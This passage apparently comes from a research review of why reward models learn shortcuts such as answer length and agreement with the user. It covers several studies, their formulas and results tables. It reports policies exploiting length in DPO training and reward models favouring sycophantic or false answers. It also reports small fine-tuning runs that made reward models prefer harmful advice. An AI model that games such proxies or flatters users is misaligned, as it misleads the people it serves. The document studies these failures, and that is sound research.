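The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the length rule were right 70% of the time, the quality rule would need about 71,400 pairs to overtake it.

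To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured how many bits a rule takes to describe. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on unseen examples until the networks had fully learned the feature. On this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

One experiment used a custom version of Colored MNIST in which the digit's shape always determined the label and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. The switch happened at about the dataset size the theory predicted.

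In a second experiment, shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless because its meaning differed between two groups of images. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image identified its group, but a network had to memorize 100 different patterns to read it. A network that had done so could predict every label from colour. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on shape, and those trained on the most data switched to using the patterns with colour. Across many variations of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

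These results strongly support the theory, but only in a narrow setting. The researchers measured the complexity of each rule by training the same kind of small network whose behaviour they then predicted, so the theory cannot be used to predict which features a new network will treat as simple. The networks also switched between rules gradually, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have many partly useful features that a network can combine.

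The theory suggests that training should not favour a shortcut permanently if a more accurate rule exists. Encoding the labels with the shortcut takes extra bits, and this excess grows with every label. With enough data, it must exceed the bits needed to describe the better rule. But Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size, so they did not test whether a network that had already learned colour would give it up when it received more data. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues is closer to that test, and the right rule eventually emerged in it.

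By the same reasoning, adding data can help up to a point and then hurt. With a very large dataset, training favours whatever predicts the labels best, and if raters make predictable mistakes, the best predictor reproduces them. In the second experiment, networks relied most on the intended feature at intermediate amounts of data. A reward model trained on too few pairs may reward length because length is easy to learn. With very many pairs, it may instead reward the errors that raters reliably overlook.

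### Simplicity depends on the network

How simple a feature is depends on the model learning it. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared how accurately ten image classifiers separated pairs of categories, such as flowers and aquatic mammals. The classifiers agreed only partly about which pairs were hard. For one classifier, the similarity between the two categories' average images explained almost none of the variation in difficulty. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses the term "availability" for how easily a network can use a feature, and finds that networks can favor a more available feature over one that predicts the label better.

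Reward models start from pretrained language models, so which rules are simple for them depends on pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex rules, because the network already contains much of what those rules need. If it cut the extra description length of the quality rule in the example from 5,000 bits to 500, training would favor that rule after about 3,100 pairs instead of 31,300.

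A model can have a feature available without preferring it, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify sentences for which two rules gave the same answer. One rule concerned grammar, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other concerned the surface of the text, such as whether the sentence exceeded a certain length or whether "the" came before "a". They then tested the model on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers.

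Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on relatively little text could learn the grammatical rules when nothing else predicted the label, but they followed surface rules when both kinds predicted it equally well. Only the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favored the grammatical rules with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with examples whose labels fit only the grammatical rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to adopt that rule.

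This result bears on Wentworth's argument that pretraining may supply a concept of human values for preference training to use. RoBERTa could represent grammatical features long before it came to prefer them, so a network may likewise contain a good concept of human values and still rely on length. But the preference for surface features weakened with more pretraining, and current language models have read far more than 30 billion words. It is less clear whether that is enough for features such as factual accuracy, because checking a fact is much harder than finding the main verb.

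Other work supports the idea that the starting point matters. Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this finding and reports a similar bias towards easily extracted features in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. If so, a policy may also learn these features first, including those that a biased reward model rewards.

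### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one of their tasks, Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well by detecting water.

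They trained networks in the ordinary way, then kept everything but the last layer, which they replaced with a new one trained on a small set of examples where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The new layer could only change how much weight the existing features received. The table shows each network's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst, which is usually one where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

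| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: whether a comment is toxic | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The gains were smaller on the two language tasks, which are closer to reward modelling. All four networks were pretrained, so the useful features may have come from pretraining rather than the biased data. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the examples, a new last layer recovered almost all the accuracy that the harder half of the image allowed. The networks had learned the harder feature during ordinary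 training, but their original last layer gave it too little weight.

Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons in their networks had learned the shortcut and the right rule. Retraining worked by reducing the last layer's reliance on the shortcut neurons. The improvement was largest early in training, when the network's predictions still depended mostly on the shortcut.

Retraining the last layer does not fully restore accuracy when the shortcut holds for every training example. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) joined digits to photographs so that each digit always appeared with the same two of four categories. On test images without this link, the network scored 49.2%. Retraining the last layer raised this to 68.1%, but a network trained only on the photographs reached 87.8%. Some of the information needed to tell the categories apart had apparently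 never reached the last layer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) also tested medical data and found that the retrained networks remained vulnerable to shortcuts.

The usual reward model also ends in a linear layer. If the numbers that reach this layer encode whether an answer is correct, developers could reduce a length bias by retraining the layer on pairs where length does not predict the label. If the bias remained, correctness might be missing from those numbers, or tied too closely to length for a linear layer to separate the two. Preference data contain many exceptions to every known proxy, so they are more like the 95% case than the 100% case. This suggests that reward models learn much of what they need but give it too little weight.

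## Do reward models learn length first, and does it stay?

Many reward models rely on length, and some keep doing so after training on thousands of pairs in which the shorter answer won. They may also learn to favour length before anything else, but this is less certain. Three studies come closest to testing it, but one leaves out the start of training, one follows a policy instead of a reward model, and one examines only finished models.

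### A weak pattern in the labels

Singhal and colleagues found that always preferring the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. They then trained reward models and measured the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not affect the result. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

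A correlation between length and score does not measure the size of a length bonus. A reward model that gave a tiny bonus for length and had learned nothing else would have a correlation of 1. The numbers therefore don't quite support the description in *Patterning in Practice* of reward models amplifying a mild imbalance in the labels. The WebGPT model's correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in its scores, so it had learned little else that separated the answers. Its accuracy also suggests this. It agreed with 61.5% of the labels, about six points more than the length rule alone, while the Stack and RLCD models beat the rule by 10 and 17 points.

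Singhal and colleagues then changed the training data in three ways. In one version, they balanced it by length, discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every size of length difference. In a second, they kept only the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident. In a third, they added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between length and its scores.

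| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Off-topic pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, so in those two datasets the pretrained network favoured length only when the labels leaned slightly that way. On WebGPT, accuracy also fell almost to chance, so most of the original model's modest accuracy had come from length. The Stack model still reached 61.9% accuracy. A policy trained against it wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens versus 203), and simulated raters preferred its answers to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time.

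On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the labels. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias is harder to eliminate there. Alternatively, the model may have learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as detail. Some of RLCD's losing answers came from instructions to be unhelpful, so the winning answers may have been more detailed. If the model learned to favour detail, its scores would correlate with length on new answers even if it gave no weight to length itself.

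The off-topic pairs reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. All the original pairs were still in the data, so a model could fit their labels without a correlation as high as 0.72. However, the added pairs themselves push slightly against length. The winner in each is an answer that lost its original comparison, and the loser is one that won, so the winners tend to be shorter.

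### Confident predictions follow length

To see why length had so much influence, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They then grouped the pairs by the average of this difference across epochs and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each group.

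Most pairs had an average gap near zero that changed little from epoch to epoch. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently ranked wrongly. In both groups, then, the model usually scored the longer answer higher. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the preferred answer, may dominate training.

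The evidence that easy pairs are the main cause of the length bias is mixed. Any model that scores mainly by length will be confident when the lengths differ, whether or not it is right, so the pattern follows from the correlation already measured between length and score. If easy pairs were the main cause, training without them should have weakened the bias considerably. It did on Stack, but on WebGPT the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

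The analysis also cannot show what the models learned first, because Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch to reduce noise and averaged the later ones together. An order of learning would be easiest to see in the first epoch, which is often the only one. The reward models in *Patterning in Practice*, for example, trained for a single epoch.

The many pairs with a gap near zero are a problem for the early-commitment argument, because each still produces as strong a gradient on the scores as it did at the start of training. A length rule that is right on 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs leaves 93% to 99% of the original gradient toward quality, by the earlier formula $4q(1-q)$. With that much gradient left, these models may have failed to learn more because they lacked features that predicted the remaining labels, or because the labels were too noisy for any feature to predict.

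These experiments show that the reward models of 2023 relied on length, but the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested do not favour it in the same way.

### When length should come first

Theory gives a rough idea of how strong length would have to be. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives the exact condition for a simple network to learn a misleading feature faster than the correct one at the start of training:

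$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

Here $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the misleading and correct features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the misleading feature matches the label. The network can learn nothing from a feature that matches only half the labels, however strong that feature is.

If $\alpha$ is the length rule's accuracy, length would have to be 8.8 times as strong as quality to be learned first on WebGPT, 5.2 times as strong on Stack and 3.8 times as strong on RLCD. These figures assume that quality predicts every label. If it predicts only 75% of them, the required ratios halve to 4.4, 2.6 and 1.9. Nobody has measured the two strengths in a reward model, and the theory covers a much simpler network. But the calculation shows that a feature as weakly informative as length is learned first only if it registers much more strongly in the network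 than quality does.

The theory also predicts that if a network learns the misleading feature first, its loss on the examples that contradict the feature rises at the start of training, while its loss on the others falls. In a reward model, the loss on pairs where the shorter answer won should therefore rise before it falls. Singhal and colleagues had the right kind of data to test this, but they excluded the first epoch.

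### Length in the first tenth of an epoch

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at the start of training, though in a policy rather than a reward model. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, and tested copies saved during training. The winning answers in that collection are only slightly longer than the losing ones, averaging 79.6 tokens compared with 75.7.

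The policy's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The policy's win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept drifting from the starting model, but the win rate did not improve.

In a second run, Park and colleagues added a term for length to the loss:

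$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward, $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the correction. The added term gives the longer answer a head start that the policy did not have to learn. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the loss starts as though that answer led by one point, and the pair's initial pull drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pull rises to 0.73. Pairs that contradict the length rule therefore have more influence than pairs that fit it from the first step.

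With this loss, the answers lengthened little during training, and the win rate rose steadily. By the end, the corrected policy had a higher win rate than the ordinary one. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence from the starting model was less than 40% of the ordinary policy's. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers, so its bias cannot explain the higher win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn more complex features.

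This is the best evidence that length is learned early, but the length of a policy's answers is an unusually sensitive measure. A policy with a 1.25% chance of stopping after each token writes answers that average 80 tokens. If training lowers that chance to 0.625%, the average doubles to 160, even though the policy's choice at each token has barely changed. Rapid growth in length can therefore come from a very small change in what the network has learned.

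The implicit reward looks less biased than the policy. When Park and colleagues applied it to answers from the dataset, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers written by the trained policy, length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a structural weakness of methods like DPO.

Part of the second result follows from how DPO defines the reward. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on text the policy wrote, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer answers therefore get more reward on average, regardless of what the policy has learned about length. An ordinary reward model gives one score at the last token and doesn't have this built-in tendency, so DPO is an imperfect substitute for one.

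The corrected run doesn't show that early learning has lasting effects either. Its loss counteracted length throughout training, so the better result could be due to the correction in the second epoch rather than in the first few steps. Comparing a run corrected only at the start with one corrected only later would separate the two effects.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some indirect evidence that length is learned first. Policies that were allowed to drift only a little from the starting model relied more on length in their implicit rewards, as did weaker models. The paper hypothesizes that models with limited capacity, or limited room to change, rely more on simple features. However, it found that the length correction did not prevent over-optimization, and that at small amounts of drift the corrected model did worse than the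 ordinary one. The steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw may therefore not hold in other settings.

A comparison from maths training suggests that learning a simple feature early need not prevent later progress. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), one policy received a reward only for the format of its solution, and another for a correct answer. The two improved almost equally for the first 15 steps. The format-only policy then stopped improving, even after 100 steps, while the other continued. The policy rewarded for correctness apparently learned good formatting first and then improved in other ways. This was an easier case, though, because format and correctness don't compete in the way that padding and quality can.

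*DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that could help test whether actual reward models learn length first. It makes variants of each chosen answer that keep the meaning but change surface features, and scores them with the reward model at every training step. If a change shifts the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers or reverses their order, the method reduces the pair's weight in the loss. The method is meant to correct the model during training, but the same measurements could show when the model becomes sensitive to length and when it becomes sensitive to errors. Until somebody makes that comparison, the claim that reward models learn length first is plausible but unproven.

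### Models that memorize the exceptions

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova studied what happens to pairs that break a simple rule. They used two collections of conversations in which people rated answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with first answers from 21 language models. The English part of COMMUNITY that they used has about 137,000 pairs, with all answers from one language model.

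For each collection, they trained the same small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of the data. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They assigned whole users to subsets, so a model could not learn about a missing pair from the same person's other ratings. This let them calculate how much the presence of a pair in the training data affected the model's prediction for it:

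$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the observed label. If $p$ averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.3 when it isn't, the memorization score is 0.6, and the model gets the pair right only because it trained on that pair.

The researchers then described each answer with 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone and compliance with the request. They trained a small network to predict the three quantities in the formula from the differences between the two answers, along with information about the users and the models. Finally, they used Shapley values to divide each prediction into a contribution from each feature. The table shows the average size of these contributions for groups of features, and only the relative sizes matter.

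| Feature group | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | COMMUNITY, seen pairs | COMMUNITY, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
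| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity mattered at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The models usually picked the winner without having trained on the pair if it was the longer or more complex answer, but tended to need that training if it was the shorter or simpler one. A separate analysis of PRISM, using an automated search for features, found that the most memorized pairs often had very brief winning answers, some of them a single word.

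The models had therefore fitted the exceptions while still following the rule. This means a proxy could persist for a different reason than the one in the early-commitment argument. Pairs that contradict a proxy have the strongest effect on the scores during training, which is why DavidW expects them to correct it. But if the network can fit these pairs by memorizing each one, they stop affecting the scores, and the network gets no better at judging new answers.

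Longer training makes this memorization more likely. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to study memorization, and the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as it would if the models had memorized pairs from earlier ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one epoch, then fell by the end of the third from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Reward models trained for a single epoch may memorize fewer exceptions, in which case any length bias they keep would need another explanation.

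*What do Reward Models Memorize?* calls the models' use of length overgeneralization, but the pattern would appear even if their length bonus were accurate. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a reward model learns this rate accurately. On unseen pairs, it gives the observed label a probability of 0.6 when the longer answer won and 0.4 when the shorter one did. If training on those pairs raises both probabilities to 0.9, the memorization scores are the increases, 0.3 and 0.5. The exceptions look more memorized even though the model has not exaggerated the raters' preference. The study therefore shows that the length rule survives training on its exceptions, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the rule is too strong.

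Other shortcuts mattered more than length. On PRISM, the models depended most on which language model had written the answer, which they could recognize only from the answer's style. On COMMUNITY, they had memorized the preferences of a group of less educated users, most of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The strength of the user's preference mattered much more on pairs seen in training than on unseen pairs, so the models had memorized many clear-cut cases that an ideal reward model would get right without memorizing them.

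The sycophancy features, which recorded whether an answer supported the user's view of a situation, contributed little on average in either collection. Those averages include the many pairs in which the two answers did not differ in this respect. The exception was accepting the user's framing without question. When only the winning answer did this, the models did worse on unseen pairs and had to memorize the result. A model that strongly preferred such answers would have found those pairs easy.

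The results are associations, and the researchers did not alter the models' internal features to test what caused their scores. Each pair was missing from only five training runs, so the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results. All the measurements come from the end of training, so they don't show which features the models learned first.

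### Does removing the shortcut improve judgement?

If length keeps a reward model from learning about quality, removing length as a cue should make the model better at judging quality. The corrected DPO policy's win rate kept rising, which fits this prediction, but the policy may have done better only because it avoided bloated answers. A test that ranks answers of the same style is more informative, because the model can't use length or formatting to tell them apart.

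*Patterning in Practice* estimated how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained a 9-billion-parameter model. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, implemented by swapping their labels. In the hard setting, where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but in the easy setting it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

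Changing the weights made the model much less dependent on style, but no better overall at judging content. The pairs contained enough information to train a less biased model, so the bias was not inevitable. But the bias seems to have done little to stop the model from learning about quality.

A second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject, was a partial exception. Accuracy on chat answers of the same style rose from 73.2% to 77.7%, but barely changed on code and fell slightly on maths. The overall score on RewardBench 2 also dropped by 4.3 points. The 2023 balancing experiments also lowered accuracy on all three datasets, although the discarded pairs may explain part of that loss. These results give little support to the idea that simple features generally crowd out better ones, though they may do so for some kinds of question.

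### Can later training undo an early preference?

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how firmly a finished reward model holds its preferences. They took two Skywork-V2 models that had been trained on 26 million pairs and trained them for one more epoch on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label favoured the harmful answer. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and amount of hedging, so the models could not rely on those features.

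Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice. It did so in 87.6% of them after training on the medical pairs and in 97.6% after training on the financial ones. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points. As a control, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice, with the politer answer in each pair labeled as preferred. That model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs.

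A small amount of later data can therefore reverse a preference that a reward model learned from a much larger dataset. This makes it hard to believe a strong version of early commitment, in which the first preferences become fixed. But all 1,000 pairs contradicted the old preference. In the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the shorter answer won only 37% to 44% of the time, so most pairs continued to reinforce the length rule. Later training on such data is unlikely to remove the rule entirely, regardless of when the model learned it.

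Length bias persists in some reward models, but these studies do not link this to early learning. None of them varied what a model learned first and then trained every version on the same later data. Labels that favour longer answers, features that usually accompany length, and memorized exceptions can each preserve the bias even if the model did not learn length first.

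## Is sycophancy a shortcut, or an accurate reading of what raters reward?

Sycophancy in a reward model may come from label bias. If raters tend to choose the answer that takes the user's side, a model that accurately predicts their choices will favor that answer too. This explanation is weak for length preference, because the raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly rejected padding. It is more plausible for sycophancy, because people may well enjoy hearing that they are right.

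### How far the labels lean towards agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a lean in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's collection of conversations. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature:

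$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features as the score, so each weight is the number of points by which the labels favor a feature when the other features are equal.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views had the largest effect in the main analysis, ahead of an authoritative tone, and truthfulness also helped. When the researchers dropped parts of the data or single features, agreement remained among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes overtook it.

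A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of 0.24 points. This is slightly more than the 0.2-point gap that raised agreement from 30% to 98% under a strong tilt in the earlier example.

However, agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and users are often right. The regression controlled for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. Where GPT-4 missed an error, the estimated effect of agreement could have included some of the effect of truthfulness.

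In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this question by sorting pairs of answers by whether the user's claim was valid. They used Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has labels from people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Most of the remaining pairs were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, respectively.

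The same margin varies with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Part of raters' preference for agreeable answers is justified, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually correct. In Anthropic's data, the margin in favor of agreeable answers almost disappears for invalid moral claims, and in Community Alignment it reverses. Chatbot Arena is the exception, as its largest margin in the table is for the claims where agreement is least appropriate. Users who seemed closed to disagreement also favored agreeable answers more strongly.

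Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest an explanation between label bias and a pure training fault. When a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may reward agreement for good reasons, yet a reward model trained on them may learn to associate agreement with reward in all cases. Agreement would then be a proxy feature learned from mostly sound labels. The study did not train a reward model on these labels, so it could not check whether this happens. It also used language models for grading, though two further graders produced results in the same overall direction.

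### When the flattering answer is false

Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false answers directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The sycophantic answers defended the misconception at length. The researchers chose each one from 4,096 attempts using a reward model, so it was about as persuasive as they could make it.

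The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates its bias toward agreement, because a bare correction could be as brief as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one. But for the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

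Crowd workers without internet access also made the second comparison, with five workers judging each pair. They usually chose the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had no opinion to defend. Some may have believed it, and others may have found the false argument convincing. Labels can therefore favour sycophantic answers because raters cannot spot the error, even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Better-informed raters would help with that problem, but they could still prefer flattery.

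Another experiment suggests that the reward model had information about truthfulness that its usual scores didn't fully reflect. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. With this preface, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers in best-of-N sampling. Without it, about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic at N = 4,096. Selecting with perfect knowledge of the truth would have reduced that to about 25%, so truthful candidates were often available.

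When the starting model had no instruction to flatter, best-of-N selection with the ordinary reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. One would expect such mixed results if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased choices by raters produce a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt containing a false claim, and let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with it and $y_0$ one that corrects it. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds by which agreeing answers beat correcting ones:

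$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a comparison are the difference between the two scores. If the reward model matches every probability, each term in the average $B$ is therefore $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$, and $B$ is the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones. When $B$ is positive, agreeing answers score higher on average, and light optimization makes agreement more common.

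Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative $B$, because one large loss can outweigh many narrow wins. In an invented example, 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.41. The other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is −0.09, so agreeing answers score lower on average.

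If all corrections have the same score, this reversal matters only at tilts below about 0.1, where the negative average lowers the agreement rate. At a tilt of 1, training has suppressed the absurd answers, and the plausible ones raise agreement from 30% to 37%.

A reward model that fits its data imperfectly can still inherit the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that if all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's average error on these comparisons is $\varepsilon$, then

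$$\text{mean score gap} \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

When probabilities are between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points could cancel 0.22 of the 0.24 points that a 56% preference would contribute, so the guarantee is weak for mild biases. The paper also constructs a set of inconsistent preferences for which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. Xing found this kind of inconsistency in real votes from Chatbot Arena.

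Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects the preferences in the data and is not a failure of reward modelling. Their theory cannot establish this, because it assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can take any shape, which make shortcuts unnecessary. The theorems prove that biased raters are enough to produce a sycophantic reward, but they don't show how much of the bias in actual reward models comes from raters.

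### Do people label their own prompts differently?

Raters might favour agreement with the user because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also favour whichever answer matches their own belief. This second cause of sycophancy should be strongest when raters label answers to prompts they wrote, because someone who states a misconception usually holds it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters do.

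Chatbot Arena's large margin for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. But the three collections also differ in their raters, instructions and answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would have each prompt's author and an independent rater label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each set of labels. Independent labels would probably not remove the problem entirely, because some of the independent crowd workers who judged the misconceptions still chose false answers.

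### A wrong hint can override a right answer

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used a reward model to score the possible answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, and kept only the questions where the correct answer scored highest. They then added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options, and scored the answers again.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
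|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

All five models ranked the correct answer first before the suggestion, so the last column would be 100% if correct hints never made a model switch to a wrong answer. The Llama-based Skywork model reached only 89.3%, so some of its mistakes after wrong hints may come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. That sensitivity can't explain the AllenAI model's mistakes, because that model almost always kept the right answer after a correct hint and lost it more than half the time after a wrong one.

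The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. This model was close to chance on such questions, so it probably passed many of them by luck. It sided with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, which suggests that it had little knowledge for the hint to override. Lucky guesses are a smaller problem for the newer models, but the test did not separate confident answers from those chosen by a narrow margin. Giving some weight to the user's opinion is reasonable when a reward model is unsure.

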